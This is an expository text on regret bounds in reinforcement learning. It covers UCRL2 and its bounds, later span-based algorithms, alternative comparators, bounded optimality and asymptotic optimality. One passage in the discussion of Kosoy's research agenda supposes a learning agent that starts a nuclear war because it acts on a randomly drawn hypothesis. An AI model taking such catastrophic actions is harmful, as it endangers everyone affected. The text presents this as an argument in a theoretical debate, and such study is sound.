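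The diameter $D$ measures how hard it is to get around in an MDP. For each pair of states, take the policy that travels from one to the other fastest, and count its expected number of steps. The diameter is the largest of these numbers:

$$D = \max_{s \neq s'} \min_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\text{steps from } s \text{ to } s' \text{ under } \pi\big]$$

A row of ten rooms has a diameter of 9 if a robot can move one room in either direction per step. If each attempted move fails half the time and leaves the robot where it is, the diameter is 18. If the robot can pass through one of the doors in only one direction, the diameter is infinite.

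A finite diameter $D$ rules out traps, because some policy can get from any state to any other in at most $D$ steps on average. Each step's reward is at most 1, so the learner loses at most about $D$ in reward while recovering from a mistake. Without such a limit, a single exploratory action could lose the learner a share of all its future reward, and its regret could grow in proportion to time. Resetting the environment every $H$ steps gives similar protection, because no mistake has effects beyond the next reset. For that setting, *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) reports a lower bound on regret of order $\sqrt{H^2SAT}$, which several recent algorithms match.

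The algorithm that Jaksch, Ortner and Auer proposed, UCRL2, works in episodes. At the start of each one, it

1. estimates every mean reward and transition probability from its records;
2. forms the set of all MDPs that are close enough to these estimates to be plausible, with a tolerance that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$ for an action it has tried $N$ times in a given state;
3. finds the MDP in this set that offers the highest average reward, together with a nearly optimal policy for it;
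4. follows that policy until it has taken some action in some state as often during the episode as in all earlier episodes together.

The set in the third step contains infinitely many MDPs, so UCRL2 treats the choice of a plausible model as part of the choice of action. For each state and action, it shifts as much probability as the tolerance allows from the least valuable next states to the most valuable one. It then repeats the ordinary backward calculation of values until they settle.

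If the optimistic model is roughly right, the learner earns close to the best possible reward. If it is wrong, the learner goes where the model predicted high reward, does not find it, and collects data that correct the model.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, for any $\delta$ the user chooses, the regret of UCRL2 is at most

$$34 \cdot D S \sqrt{A T \ln(T/\delta)}.$$

Jaksch and colleagues also state a lower bound. For any algorithm whatever, there is an MDP with $S$ states, $A$ actions and diameter $D$ in which its expected regret is at least

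$$0.015 \cdot \sqrt{DSAT},$$

provided that $S$ and $A$ are at least 10 and that $D$ and $T$ are large enough. The dependence on time is the same in both formulas, apart from the logarithm. They differ by a factor of about $\sqrt{DS}$, and Jaksch, Ortner and Auer conjectured that the lower bound had the right exponents.

### What the proofs take from the informed agent

UCB1 and UCRL2 run without access to the informed agent. Their proofs use its value, which for UCRL2 is the single number $\rho^*$, but do not require a working copy of it.

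The true MDP is very probably in the set of plausible models. UCRL2 plans for the most favourable model in the set, so its predicted average reward $\tilde\rho$ is at least $\rho^*$, apart from a small planning error. The proof can therefore replace $\rho^*$ with $\tilde\rho$ in the formula for regret, which leaves the difference between the learner's predicted and actual rewards. This difference does not involve the informed agent, so the proof works without calculating $\rho^*$ or finding an optimal policy.

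The rest of the proof is about how fast the learner's model improves. After $N$ trials of an action in a state, the error in the estimated transition probabilities is of order $\sqrt{S/N}$. Ending up in the wrong state reduces the total reward by at most about $D$, so each trial loses at most about $D\sqrt{S/N}$. Adding $1/\sqrt{N}$ over all the trials of one action in one state gives about $2\sqrt{N}$. There are $SA$ state-action pairs and $T$ trials in total. The sum over all pairs is largest when the trials are spread evenly, so it is at most of order $\sqrt{SAT}$. Multiplying by $D\sqrt{S}$ gives $DS\sqrt{AT}$, the rate in the theorem.

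A lower bound requires the informed agent's value, but the theorist chooses the MDPs and can keep them simple. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer build theirs from pairs of states, one with reward 0 and the other with reward 1. For 10 states, 10 actions, a diameter of 20 and a million steps, their construction gives 20 candidate actions for reaching a rewarding state. Nineteen succeed with probability 0.2, and one, chosen at random and hidden from the learner, succeeds with probability 0.2004. An agent that knows the good action averages a reward of 0.5005 per step in the long run, against 0.5 for everyone else. A learner must either waste many steps searching for that action or forgo the difference. The construction makes the advantage smaller when the learner has more steps, so the search stays hard.

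The constant in this lower bound is less well established than the rate. The printed proof gives 0.015 with the building blocks' dimensions in place of $D$, $S$ and $A$, which supports at most a quarter of the stated constant. Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026), in *Finite Constant Frontiers and Auditable Regret Certificates for Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, have since used a different construction to derive larger constants of 0.0200 for MDPs with at least 40 states and 10 actions, and up to 0.0291 under stricter conditions. Both results also require a sufficiently large diameter and number of steps.

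For MDPs with 40 states, 10 actions and a diameter of 64, the lower bound means that every learner has an expected regret of at least 3,200 over a million steps in some MDP of that size. UCRL2's guarantee for the same MDPs, with $\delta = 0.05$, allows a regret of more than a billion, although only a million units of reward are available. The guarantee falls below the total available reward only after about 2.4 trillion steps. Shihab and colleagues warn against dividing one published constant by the other, because the upper bound holds with high probability and contains a logarithm, whereas the lower bound applies to expected regret and has no logarithm.

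### Closing the gap

Later theorists narrowed the gap partly by replacing the diameter, which counts journeys that a sensible agent would never make. *Finding good policies in average-reward Markov Decision Processes without prior knowledge* (2024) gives an example in which the diameter grows exponentially with the number of states because one transition, from the most valuable state to the least valuable, is extremely unlikely. An optimal agent has no reason to make that transition. The bias span, written $\mathrm{sp}(h^*)$, is a better measure of how much reward a mistake can lose. It is the largest difference in long-run total reward between starting in one state and starting in another. It is at most the number of states in this example, and it never exceeds the diameter in any MDP.

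The lower bound becomes $\sqrt{\mathrm{sp}(h^*)\,SAT}$, up to a constant, when the span replaces the diameter. Zhang and Ji reached this rate in 2019 with an algorithm called EBF, but it must be given an upper bound on the span and requires solving optimisation problems for which they had no efficient method. Boone and Zhang removed both restrictions in *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs* (2024). Their polynomial-time algorithm, PMEVI-DT, keeps the optimistic planning of UCRL2 but also estimates from the data how much more one state is worth than another, and discards optimistic models that conflict with those estimates.

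Up to logarithms, the gap closed in 2024, but only for extremely long runs. Boone and Zhang's bound has a second term that grows almost as fast as the first and has a much larger factor. In *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs*, Zamir, Zurek and Chen (2026) calculate how long a run must be before the bound reaches the optimal rate, and give an algorithm whose bound reaches it far sooner. The table applies their formulas to an MDP with 40 states, 10 actions and a span of 10, leaving out constants and logarithms.

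| Algorithm | Must know the span | Efficient to compute | Steps before the optimal rate applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCRL2 (2010) | no | yes | never |
| EBF (2019) | yes | no | about $10^{25}$ |
| PMEVI-DT (2024) | no | yes | about $10^{94}$ |
| Zamir and colleagues (2026), span unknown | no | yes | 64 million |
| Zamir and colleagues (2026), span known | yes | yes | 6.4 million |

Even with two states, two actions and a span of 1, the formula for PMEVI-DT gives about $10^{18}$ steps. The algorithm of Zamir, Zurek and Chen also adapts to easier environments. If the outcome of every action is certain, its regret almost stops growing.

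They also prove that some of the remaining start-up regret is unavoidable. Without advance knowledge of the span, no algorithm can reduce the terms outside the leading one below the order of $\mathrm{sp}(h^*)^2SA$, and the terms for their algorithm exceed this by a factor of about $S^2$. A learner that knows the span, but nothing else about the environment, can do better when the span is large compared with the number of states.

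### What low regret leaves open

Regret counts steps in the environment and doesn't include the computation between them. EBF beats UCRL2 by this measure, although nobody has an efficient way to run EBF. UCB1 needs a few arithmetic operations per arm. With the same tolerances as UCRL2, PMEVI-DT needs on the order of $DS^3AT$ operations, which becomes prohibitive when there are many states.

Large numbers of states also weaken the guarantees. A black-and-white screen of ten by ten pixels can show about $10^{30}$ images. If each image is a separate state, the bounds are too loose to be useful within any realistic time. A better algorithm would not help, because the lower bound applies to every algorithm that must handle all MDPs of that size. Useful guarantees for large problems require a narrower class of MDPs, for example one in which similar images call for similar actions.

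A learner with very low regret on one class of environments may behave absurdly outside that class. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes a learner for bandits that takes the worse of two actions as long as its observations alternate perfectly, and switches permanently to the better one when the pattern breaks. In any bandit the pattern soon breaks, so the learner loses very little. But an environment that alternates by a fixed rule is not a bandit, and there the learner takes the worse action forever.

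An algorithm with a better guarantee also does not necessarily perform better. Auer and colleagues tested a variant of UCB1 that estimates how much each arm's payoffs vary. It did substantially better than UCB1 in essentially all their experiments, but they could not prove a regret bound for it.

A bound on total regret does not show when the losses occur. A learner that loses 1 at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on has lost 1,000 after a million steps. Its regret is sublinear, but it never stops making mistakes. UCB1 also keeps returning to the worse arm, at longer and longer intervals. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer bound the probability of a mistake at each late step for a different rule, which explores at random with a probability that falls over time. This guarantee is stronger, but it requires the learner to know in advance a lower bound on the gap between the best arm and the second best.

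The total also doesn't show how large the worst single loss is. A regret of 1,000 may consist of a thousand losses of 1 or a single loss of 1,000. The theorems limit individual losses by assuming that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the learner can undo any damage in $D$ steps on average. For a wider range of rewards, Jaksch, Ortner and Auer multiply the bound by the range. If a crash loses a million times as much reward as an ordinary step can earn, the guarantee becomes about a million times weaker. Before UCB1 calculates its first index, it pulls every arm once, including any that an informed agent would never pull.

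## The case for comparing an agent with what was open to it

The informed agent knows the reward each arm of a bandit gives before the first pull, which no learner could know. Some theorists therefore prefer a comparator that starts with the same information as the learner. Others also want it to run on the same machine as the learner. Both groups want to measure only how much better the learner could have done.

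### A door with a password

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, argues that regret bounds become very weak when the environment class includes worlds with a hard-coded secret. Suppose a door opens only to a certain 20-bit password. The agent tries one password per step, earning nothing until it enters the right one and 1 per step from then on.

The informed agent enters the right password at once. A learner has $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, passwords to choose from. If it never repeats one, it needs

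$$\frac{1 + 2^{20}}{2} \approx 524{,}288$$

tries on average. All but the last of these fail, so its regret is about half a million. As with Hutter's combination lock, a failed try rules out only one setting, so no learner can do better on average if all passwords are equally likely.

Kosoy also points out that a universal prior gives such environments a lot of weight. A program for the door consists of a template $P$ and the password. If the template takes $|P|$ bits and the password $n$ bits, each of the $2^n$ environments has a weight of about $2^{-(|P|+n)}$. Their total weight is about $2^{-|P|}$, however long the password is. With a 30-bit template, doors with 20-bit passwords add about $2^{19}/2^{30}$, or 0.0005, to a learner's average regret. Doors with 40-bit passwords add about $2^{39}/2^{30}$, or 512, if the agent lives long enough to finish the search. Most of the average regret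 may therefore come from secrets that no learner could have known.

The regret figure also does not show whether the learner searched well. A learner that guesses at random and forgets which passwords it has tried has practically the same regret with a 19-bit password as a perfect searcher has with a 20-bit one.

Kosoy's remedy is to put similar environments into groups and to let the comparator know the group but not the member. Suppose group $G$ has a total weight of $w(G)$, and $\xi_G$ is the mixture of the environments in it. The learner's average shortfall is then

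$$\sum_{G} w(G)\, V^{*}_{\xi_G} - \sum_{\nu} w(\nu)\, V^{\pi}_{\nu}.$$

The comparator is the informed agent if every environment forms its own group, and the Bayes-optimal agent if one group contains the whole class. Other groupings set a standard between these two. When all the 20-bit doors form one group, the comparator knows that the password has 20 bits but still has to search for it. The perfect searcher then has no regret, while the forgetful one has a regret of about 524,288.

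The result depends on how one draws the groups. Kosoy borrows a rule from algorithmic statistics. Many programs can generate a given environment, and one can split each into a program $Q$ and its input string $y$. Among the splits whose total length is close to the shortest possible, the rule picks the one with the shortest $Q$. Environments with the same $Q$ go in the same group. For the door, $Q$ describes the lock and $y$ is the password. The rule is less arbitrary than sorting environments by eye, but no program can apply it in general, because it depends on the incomputable quantity $K$.

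### Three comparators without the password

The most direct way to give the comparator the learner's information is to use the Bayes-optimal agent with the learner's own prior. The shortfall is

$$V^{*}_{\xi} - V^{\pi}_{\xi},$$

which is zero for any Bayes-optimal policy and positive for every other. On the machine with two levers, an agent that starts with the likelier lever has no shortfall, even if it turns out to be in world 2 and loses the first pull.

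Theorists who do not want to rely on a prior often choose a fixed set of policies $\Pi$ and ask, after $T$ steps, which of them would have earned the most:

$$\max_{\pi' \in \Pi} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(\pi') - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(\pi).$$

Here $r_t(\pi')$ is the reward that $\pi'$ would have received at step $t$. This reward is simplest to define when actions do not affect later rewards, as in a bandit whose payoffs may change in any way over time.

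The choice of $\Pi$ determines how demanding this comparator is. Suppose lever A pays 1 on odd steps, lever B pays 1 on even steps, and $\Pi$ contains only "always A" and "always B". Each policy earns half the available reward, so a learner that also earns half has no regret, even though it has missed a pattern that an informed agent would exploit at every step.

A standard chosen in hindsight can also be too high for even the informed agent to meet. On average, the informed agent guesses 5 of 10 fair coin flips correctly, while the better of "always heads" and "always tails", chosen after the flips, gets about 6.23. Such a comparator may use only simple policies, but choosing the best of them requires information that the learner did not have.

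The third option is to look for the policy whose worst regret in any environment of the class is as small as possible:

$$\min_{\pi} \max_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} R_m(\pi, \nu).$$

The regret in this formula is still regret against the informed agent, but the benchmark is the smallest worst case that any single policy can achieve, so part of the loss no longer counts against the learner. For the door, the best policy tries the passwords in random order without repeats and fails about 524,288 times on average, whatever the password is. A learner that tries them in a fixed order fails just as often on average, but if the password is last on its list, it fails 1,048,575 times. This is also the forgetful learner's expected number of failures, so these two learners are equally bad in the worst case, even though the fixed-order learner is twice as fast on average.

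### A safe arm and a hundred unknown ones

Leike describes a bandit for which the choice of criterion matters a great deal. Arm 1 always gives a reward of $1-\varepsilon$. Of $n$ other arms, one gives 1 and the rest give 0, but the agent does not know which one gives 1. Suppose $n = 100$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$, and the agent has 100 pulls and considers each of the other arms equally likely to be the good one.

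The Bayes-optimal agent pulls arm 1 every time. The informed agent would earn 0.01 more on each pull, so the regret is $100 \times 0.01 = 1$. Searching for the better arm isn't worthwhile, because each failed try loses 1 unit and finding the arm gains only 0.01 per pull.

Thompson sampling repeatedly draws an environment from its current beliefs and acts as though that environment were the true one. Arm 1 is not the best arm in any bandit it could draw, so it never pulls arm 1. It tries the other arms in random order and fails $(100-1)/2 = 49.5$ times on average, for a regret of about 50. It then earns 1 on every remaining pull.

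The table adds a third policy and a longer run. Each figure is expected regret against the informed agent.

| Policy | 100 pulls, all other arms equally likely | 100 pulls, arm 2 the good one with probability 0.999 | 100 pulls, worst case | 10,000 pulls, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 1 throughout | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Arm 2 once; stay if it pays, otherwise arm 1 | 1.97 | 0.002 | 1.99 | 100.99 |
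| Other arms in random order until one pays | 49.5 | 49.5 | 49.5 | 49.5 |

Each policy is the best of the three by at least one criterion. Someone with a reliable tip about arm 2 should test it, though this nearly doubles the worst case. An agent with 10,000 pulls ahead of it should search, because losing 0.01 per pull eventually adds up to more than it would lose while searching for the good arm. If all arms are equally likely to be the good one, the Bayes-optimal agent searches instead of staying with arm 1 when it has more than 4,950 pulls. Judging whether a regret of 50 is good or bad therefore requires a horizon and either a prior or a decision to do without one.

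### Whether to give up regret bounds

In 2018 Kosoy proposed a research programme that would define intelligence using regret bounds. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) describes her revised version. The comments on the original essay include a long exchange about whether such a definition should use regret at all.

Kosoy illustrated the difficulty with a panel of two buttons, A and B. One leads to heaven and the other to hell, and the agent can find out which is which only by pressing one. If it hesitates for more than a minute, it goes to hell anyway. No agent can learn with low regret a class of environments that includes both one where A leads to heaven and one where B does. Kosoy asked what assumption about the world should rule such pairs out.

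Her critic saw no reason to rule out either environment, and preferred to drop the demand for good performance in every environment and build something more like AIXI, with a fixed prior. On this view, regret bounds suit limited problems but not decisions that steer a whole civilisation. Suppose an agent assigns a 5 per cent probability to the hypothesis that a nuclear war would do good, for example by eliminating other destructive technology for a long time. If it acts on randomly drawn hypotheses, it has a 5 per cent chance of starting a war in each learning period. The critic expected a roughly Bayesian agent to have a good chance of avoiding such outcomes by using what it already knew.

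Kosoy thought that a suitable learner would discard the hypothesis that favoured war before acting on it, but she only sketched how. She agreed that one could drop regret bounds and require only that an algorithm come close to Bayes-optimality. Her intuition was against doing so, for two main reasons.

The first was computational. Coming close to Bayes-optimality seemed feasible to her for some classes that an agent can learn with low regret, but not in general. She had no proof of this and said she would welcome a refutation.

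Her other reason was that a definition of intelligence should help explain its success. Intelligent animals outcompete animals that run on instinct, and human intelligence evolved in a narrow range of environments but works far outside them. This is easier to understand if intelligence is effective in most environments than if it is only good on average over a very broad collection of them. A Bayesian agent with a simple prior may do very badly in a particular world. If it considers it plausible that lifting its left arm will send it to hell, it never lifts the arm and never learns otherwise. Kosoy called this "Bayesian paranoia". She suspected that rationality includes some optimism, and noted that the first people to experiment with electricity and chemical reactions did not know enough physics to be sure they would not destroy the world.

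The critic replied that evolution tries many priors and keeps those that work, so a good prior is no coincidence. But the critic came to agree that something remains to be explained, because Bayesian theory does not imply that any simple prior does well in our universe, and an agent with limited computing power cannot just be born knowing physics.

Kosoy and her critic were partly discussing different uses of a benchmark. Kosoy wanted to know what makes intelligence work, while her critic wanted to know what kind of agent one could trust with large decisions. The nuclear war example is a strong argument against acting on a randomly drawn hypothesis but a weaker one against measuring regret, since high regret correctly describes what an agent loses by pressing the wrong button. The argument from evolution is also incomplete, because a species can succeed with a prior that suits its own world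 but would fail in most others.

Kosoy also recognised that the button problem, like the casino wheel example, depends on what counts as the environment. If a fair coin inside the environment decides which button leads to heaven, pressing either button at random involves no regret.

Kosoy has continued to use regret bounds since then. Her master's thesis proves them for a kind of bandit in which the learner's models leave some of the probabilities open. A comment on *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* makes the stronger claim that any reasonable reinforcement-learning algorithm must have average regret that goes to zero in the limit under some natural prior. The commenter believes that this holds for deep reinforcement learning too, but adds that nobody yet knows how to describe the right prior, which makes the claim hard to test.

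A comparator with the same information as the agent has drawbacks whichever side is right. It can be much harder to compute than one that knows the environment. Finding an optimal policy for one small, known Markov decision process takes little computing, but Kosoy notes that exact Bayes-optimality is intractable even for a handful of such processes when the agent doesn't know which of them it is in. An agent can also match this comparator and achieve nothing. If a door has a 40-bit password and the agent gets a million tries, even the best searcher has only about a one-in-a-million chance of opening it, so it almost certainly earns no reward despite having no regret against the comparator.

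### The best program for a given machine

The Bayes-optimal agent has the same information as the learner but spends no time thinking. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, consider this an equally unfair advantage. A chess program that searched every line to the end would choose the right move, but it might take $10^{50}$ times too long and so would lose on time in a tournament. The textbook definition of a perfect player assumes that it always finds the best move before its clock runs out, which no program on a real computer does.

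Russell and Subramanian distinguish the agent function $f$, which gives the agent's action at each moment for everything it has perceived so far, from the program $l$ that produces those actions on a machine $M$. While the program is still computing, the agent's action is to do nothing. Many functions that some program could eventually compute are out of reach for a given machine, because it has to produce each action at the right time. They call the functions that the machine can implement feasible.

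For a set of environments $\mathbf{E}$ with a probability for each, the perfectly rational agent has the function

$$f_{\mathrm{opt}} = \arg\max_{f} V(f, \mathbf{E}),$$

while a bounded-optimal agent runs the program

$$l_{\mathrm{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E}),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of all programs that the machine can run. The value $V$ is the average utility of what happens when the machine runs the program, so it already includes the effects of every delay. The probabilities over $\mathbf{E}$ are still necessary. Limiting the comparator's computing power does not remove the need for a prior.

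The statistician I. J. Good had earlier proposed that an agent should choose, for each decision, the course of deliberation that gives the best result once the time spent deliberating is counted against it. But choosing the best deliberation also takes time, often more than the original decision. Russell and Subramanian avoid this regress by choosing among whole programs. A program fixes in advance how long the agent will think in every situation, and designers control programs rather than individual thoughts.

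A bounded-optimal program always exists if the machine's memory is finite. The Legg–Hutter score, by contrast, has no best computable agent. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory has $2^{26}$ bits, so it can hold any one of $2^{2^{26}}$ different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. At least one of these programs has the best expected results against a given population of chess grandmasters under tournament rules. Russell and Subramanian admit they cannot say which.

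### Sorting letters against the clock

They therefore prove their results for a much simpler task. A machine scans the postcode on each letter and sends the letter to a bin. Each letter is a separate problem, and the next one arrives at an unpredictable time. The machine has several recognition procedures, and the slower ones are more accurate. When the next letter arrives, the machine acts on its best answer for the current letter, or rejects the current letter if it has no answer.

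If the deadline were known exactly, the best program would be the most accurate procedure that finishes in time. If there were no deadline but each second carried a penalty of $c$, the best program would be the procedure with the highest accuracy minus $c$ times its running time. With an uncertain deadline, it may be better to run a quick procedure first and a slower one afterwards.

Russell and Subramanian give an example with three procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and produce answers worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any point in the first 10 seconds. The slowest procedure finishes in time with a probability of 0.3, so by itself it is worth only $0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.21$. The middle one is worth $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. Running the fastest and then the middle one gives

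$$0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.25,$$

because the deadline falls between the two answers with a probability of 0.5 and after both with a probability of 0.3. No sequence does better than 0.25. An agent that could run the slowest procedure in no time would earn 0.7. Measured against that agent, the best program loses 0.45 per letter, and measured against what the machine can do, it loses nothing. The mail is badly sorted in either case, and only a faster machine or better procedures would help.

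In their simulation of the mail sorter, the machine can choose from 40 neural networks, and those that run longer are more accurate. At the best arrival rate, about six letters a minute, the best sequence of networks achieves about 7 per cent more than the best single network on the same hardware. This advantage grows as the arrival times become less regular. The performance of the best sequence hardly changes, since it usually has some answer ready when a letter comes early.

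Finding the best program takes more work than finding the ideal one. If time did not matter, a designer would pick the most accurate network. With an uncertain deadline, the designer has to choose a sequence of networks. Russell and Subramanian showed that only sequences in order of increasing accuracy need to be considered, but 40 networks still allow more than a trillion of these. Their method builds the best sequence step by step and needs on the order of a million operations for 40 networks, though the number of operations also grows with the networks' total running time. John Binder showed that any method that can only look up the probability of a deadline one value at a time needs exponentially many look-ups in the worst case.

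Russell and Subramanian also measure how far a learned program falls short of the bounded-optimal one. Suppose a learning algorithm finds, for each running time, a procedure whose value is within $\varepsilon$ of the best, and estimates that value to within $\varepsilon_q$. The program that looks best according to these estimates satisfies, with high probability,

$$V(l_{\mathrm{opt}}, M, \mathbf{E}) - V(l, M, \mathbf{E}) \le \varepsilon + 2\varepsilon_q.$$

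The estimation error counts twice because the learner may overrate the program it chooses and underrate a better one. With $\varepsilon = 0.02$ and $\varepsilon_q = 0.01$, the shortfall is at most 0.04. This bound is like a regret bound, except that it compares the learner with the best program for the machine instead of the informed agent. It covers only the finished program, not what the learner loses while learning.

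### Allowing a faster machine

Strict bounded optimality is fragile. A slightly faster way to double a number may change which program is best, though nobody would call it an important discovery. Russell and Subramanian therefore define a looser standard, modelled on the way computer scientists compare algorithms while ignoring constant factors. Let $V_{\min}(l, M, n)$ be the lowest value that program $l$ earns on machine $M$ in any environment of complexity $n$. The program is asymptotically bounded-optimal if there are constants $k$ and $n_0$ such that, for every other program $l'$ and every $n > n_0$,

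$$V_{\min}(l, kM, n) \ge V_{\min}(l', M, n),$$

where $kM$ is the same machine made $k$ times faster. In their words, such a program is "basically along the right lines" and needs only better hardware.

With this allowance, one program can handle deadlines its designer did not foresee. It runs the best program for a deadline of 1 time unit, then the best one for 2 units, then for 4, 8 and so on, and gives its best answer so far when the deadline arrives. A machine four times as fast is enough, because for any deadline $t$, the first number in the series that is at least $t$ is less than $2t$. The runs up to and including that one take less than twice as long as that run alone, so less than $4t$ in total. On the faster machine, they finish before $t$. In the simulated mail sorter, this program on a machine four times as fast outperformed the best program on the original machine at every arrival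 rate tested.

The looser standard makes the comparison less fair. A program can qualify even if it needs a machine a thousand times faster than its own, and on its own machine it may miss every deadline. Russell and Subramanian acknowledge that the result is of little interest if $k$, the required speedup, is enormous. Hutter's AIXI*tl* has a similar defect, because it is compared with programs that have a time limit but takes far longer than they do.

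Kosoy's programme adds computing limits to regret bounds in stages. She would first establish what regret is possible with unlimited computing, then look for algorithms that achieve it in reasonable time. At an intermediate stage, she lets the running time grow in proportion to some power of the number of hypotheses. This allows long running times, because a 20-bit secret already gives about a million hypotheses and each further bit doubles the number. The final stage requires a reasonable running time for the full class. In 2018 she knew of guarantees at that level only in narrow settings, such as environments with few states.

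She also points out a complication that doesn't arise for the mail sorter. An agent has to compute with its hypotheses, so they must be simpler than the agent, but the universe that contains the agent is more complex than it is. The true environment is therefore not among the hypotheses, and the agent needs models that leave part of the world unspecified.

### Human minds as limited machines

Psychologists have used the same idea to judge people. In 2020 Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out an approach called resource-rational analysis, which treats human thinking as the best use of limited mental resources. The analyst describes the problem that a person has to solve, lists the strategies $H$ that the mind could carry out, and looks for the one with the best balance of results and costs:

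$$h^{*} = \arg\max_{h \in H} \big( \mathbb{E}[\text{utility of the result of } h] - \mathbb{E}[\text{cost of carrying out } h] \big).$$

The analyst then compares this strategy with what people do and revises the assumptions if the two differ.

Suppose a person makes a series of choices between two options. In each case, the evidence gives one option a 70 per cent chance of being right. The person cannot see this figure directly and can only imagine possible outcomes, each of which supports the stronger option 70 per cent of the time. Imagining an outcome takes a second, and acting on a choice takes 20 seconds. The person goes with the majority of the imagined outcomes, or guesses if they have imagined none.

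| Imagined outcomes per choice | Choices per hour | Share correct | Correct choices per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 180 | 50% | 90 |
| 1 | 171 | 58% | 99 |
| 3 | 157 | 61% | 96 |
| 5 | 144 | 63% | 91 |

Imagining a single outcome is the best strategy in the table, and a person who thought harder about each choice would get fewer right in an hour. A person who uses this strategy looks careless compared with a perfect reasoner that needed no time to think, which would always pick the stronger option and make 126 correct choices an hour.

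*The role of bounded optimization in theory testing and prediction* recommends bounded optimality to cognitive scientists because it lets them predict behaviour. If a theory specifies the mind's limits, they can work out which errors people should make, instead of only describing errors they have already observed. This works only if they also know what people are trying to achieve. Commentators on the article by Lieder and Griffiths were sympathetic to the approach but objected that it had not dealt clearly enough with how people value outcomes.

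The choice of limits matters just as much. If a machine can run only one program, that program is bounded-optimal for it, however badly it performs. If analysts can choose the available strategies, and the resources each one requires, after seeing the behaviour, they can make almost any behaviour look optimal. To avoid this, they need separate evidence about the limits, such as measurements of memory or thinking time in other tasks.

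## Whether a learner can come to match the informed agent

Whether a learner can make up for its initial ignorance through experience depends mostly on whether it can undo its mistakes. UCB1 and UCRL2 achieve low regret in environments where mistakes can be undone. In other environments, a learner may explore flawlessly and still end up performing far worse than the informed agent. Theorists have responded by setting an easier goal, restricting the environments, or giving the learner someone to ask.

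### When the first pull is final

Suppose the machine with two levers locks after the first pull, so that later pulls change nothing. In world 1, starting with lever A gives a reward of 1 at every step from then on, and starting with lever B gives 0. In world 2, the rewards are swapped.

Over $T$ steps the informed agent earns $T$ in either world. If a policy starts with A with probability $p$, its expected regret is

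$$(1-p)\,T \ \text{ in world 1} \qquad \text{and} \qquad p\,T \ \text{ in world 2}.$$

The two regrets add up to $T$, so at least one of them is $T/2$ or more, whatever the value of $p$. On the original machine they could add up to as little as 1, however long the agent played. Here, choosing the first action with a fair coin loses 5 on average over ten steps and 500,000 over a million. Always starting with A loses nothing in world 1 but $T$ in world 2.

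The losing side of this machine is a trap, a situation that the agent cannot leave and in which it gets less than it could have had before. Leike uses a similar example from Hutter's 2005 book to conclude that the general reinforcement-learning problem is not learnable, meaning that no algorithm has sublinear regret in every computable environment. Kosoy's two buttons have the same structure.

### Taking over in mid-game

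Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, define a goal that a trap does not rule out. They compare the learner with an informed agent that takes over from wherever the learner has got to. It is as if a grandmaster sat down in a club player's seat halfway through a game, and we asked how much better the grandmaster would do from that position. A policy $\pi$ is asymptotically optimal for a class of environments if, in every environment $\mu$ of the class,

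$$V^{*}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) \to 0 \quad \text{as } t \to \infty,$$

where $h_{<t}$ is the history that $\pi$ itself has produced. The division by the remaining discount weight in the definition of value matters here. Without it, both values would shrink to zero as the weight ran out, and every policy would qualify.

Histories are random, so "goes to zero" can mean several things:

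- strong asymptotic optimality: the gap goes to zero with probability 1;
- asymptotic optimality in mean: the expected gap goes to zero;
- weak asymptotic optimality: the gap averaged over all steps so far goes to zero with probability 1.

The strong form implies the other two, but neither of those implies the other. A bandit with one arm that always gives a reward of 1 and one that always gives a reward of 0 shows how they differ. The learners in the table know which arm is better but sometimes pull the other one, and they discount geometrically with $\gamma = 0.9$.

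| When the learner pulls the worse arm | Strong | In mean | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| At steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on | no | no | yes |
| With probability $1/n$, throughout the whole stretch from step $2^n$ to step $2^{n+1}-1$ | no | yes | no |
| At each step $t$ with probability $1/t$ | yes | yes | yes |

The learner in the top row, which comes from Leike, makes only 20 bad pulls in a million steps. But it never stops making them, and whenever one is about to happen, the learner's value is at least 0.1 below the informed agent's. The learner in the middle row becomes less and less likely to be in a bad stretch, but each bad stretch lasts until it makes up half of all steps so far. The learner in the bottom row makes about 14 bad pulls in its first million steps and also never stops making them. At any late step, though, a bad pull in the near future is very unlikely, so the gap between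 its value and the informed agent's shrinks steadily.

### Why a learner has to toss coins

Lattimore and Hutter prove that no deterministic policy, one that never chooses actions at random, is strongly asymptotically optimal for all computable environments. They assume only that the discount weights are computable.

Suppose such a policy exists. In environment $\mu$, the action "up" always gives a reward of 1/2 and the action "down" always gives 0. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the next three steps account for 27 per cent of the total weight, so a learner about to choose "down" three times in a row has a value of at most 0.3645, compared with 0.5 for the informed agent. This gap must shrink to zero, so after some step $T$ the learner never chooses "down" three times in a row.

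Environment $\nu$ is identical to $\mu$ up to step $T$. After that, the third "down" in a row gives a reward of 1, as does every later "down". The learner never chooses "down" three times in a row, so it sees what it would see in $\mu$ and keeps receiving at most 1/2 per step. An informed agent would keep choosing "down" and get a value of at least 0.81. The gap between their values in $\nu$ therefore stays at 0.31 or more.

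The learner can avoid this problem by choosing "down" at random, independently at each step $t$, with probability $t^{-1/3}$. This probability goes to zero, so the expected loss from exploring does too. The chance of three "down" choices in a row starting at step $t$ is about $1/t$. These chances add up to infinity, so with probability 1 the learner makes infinitely many such runs and would eventually find the reward in $\nu$.

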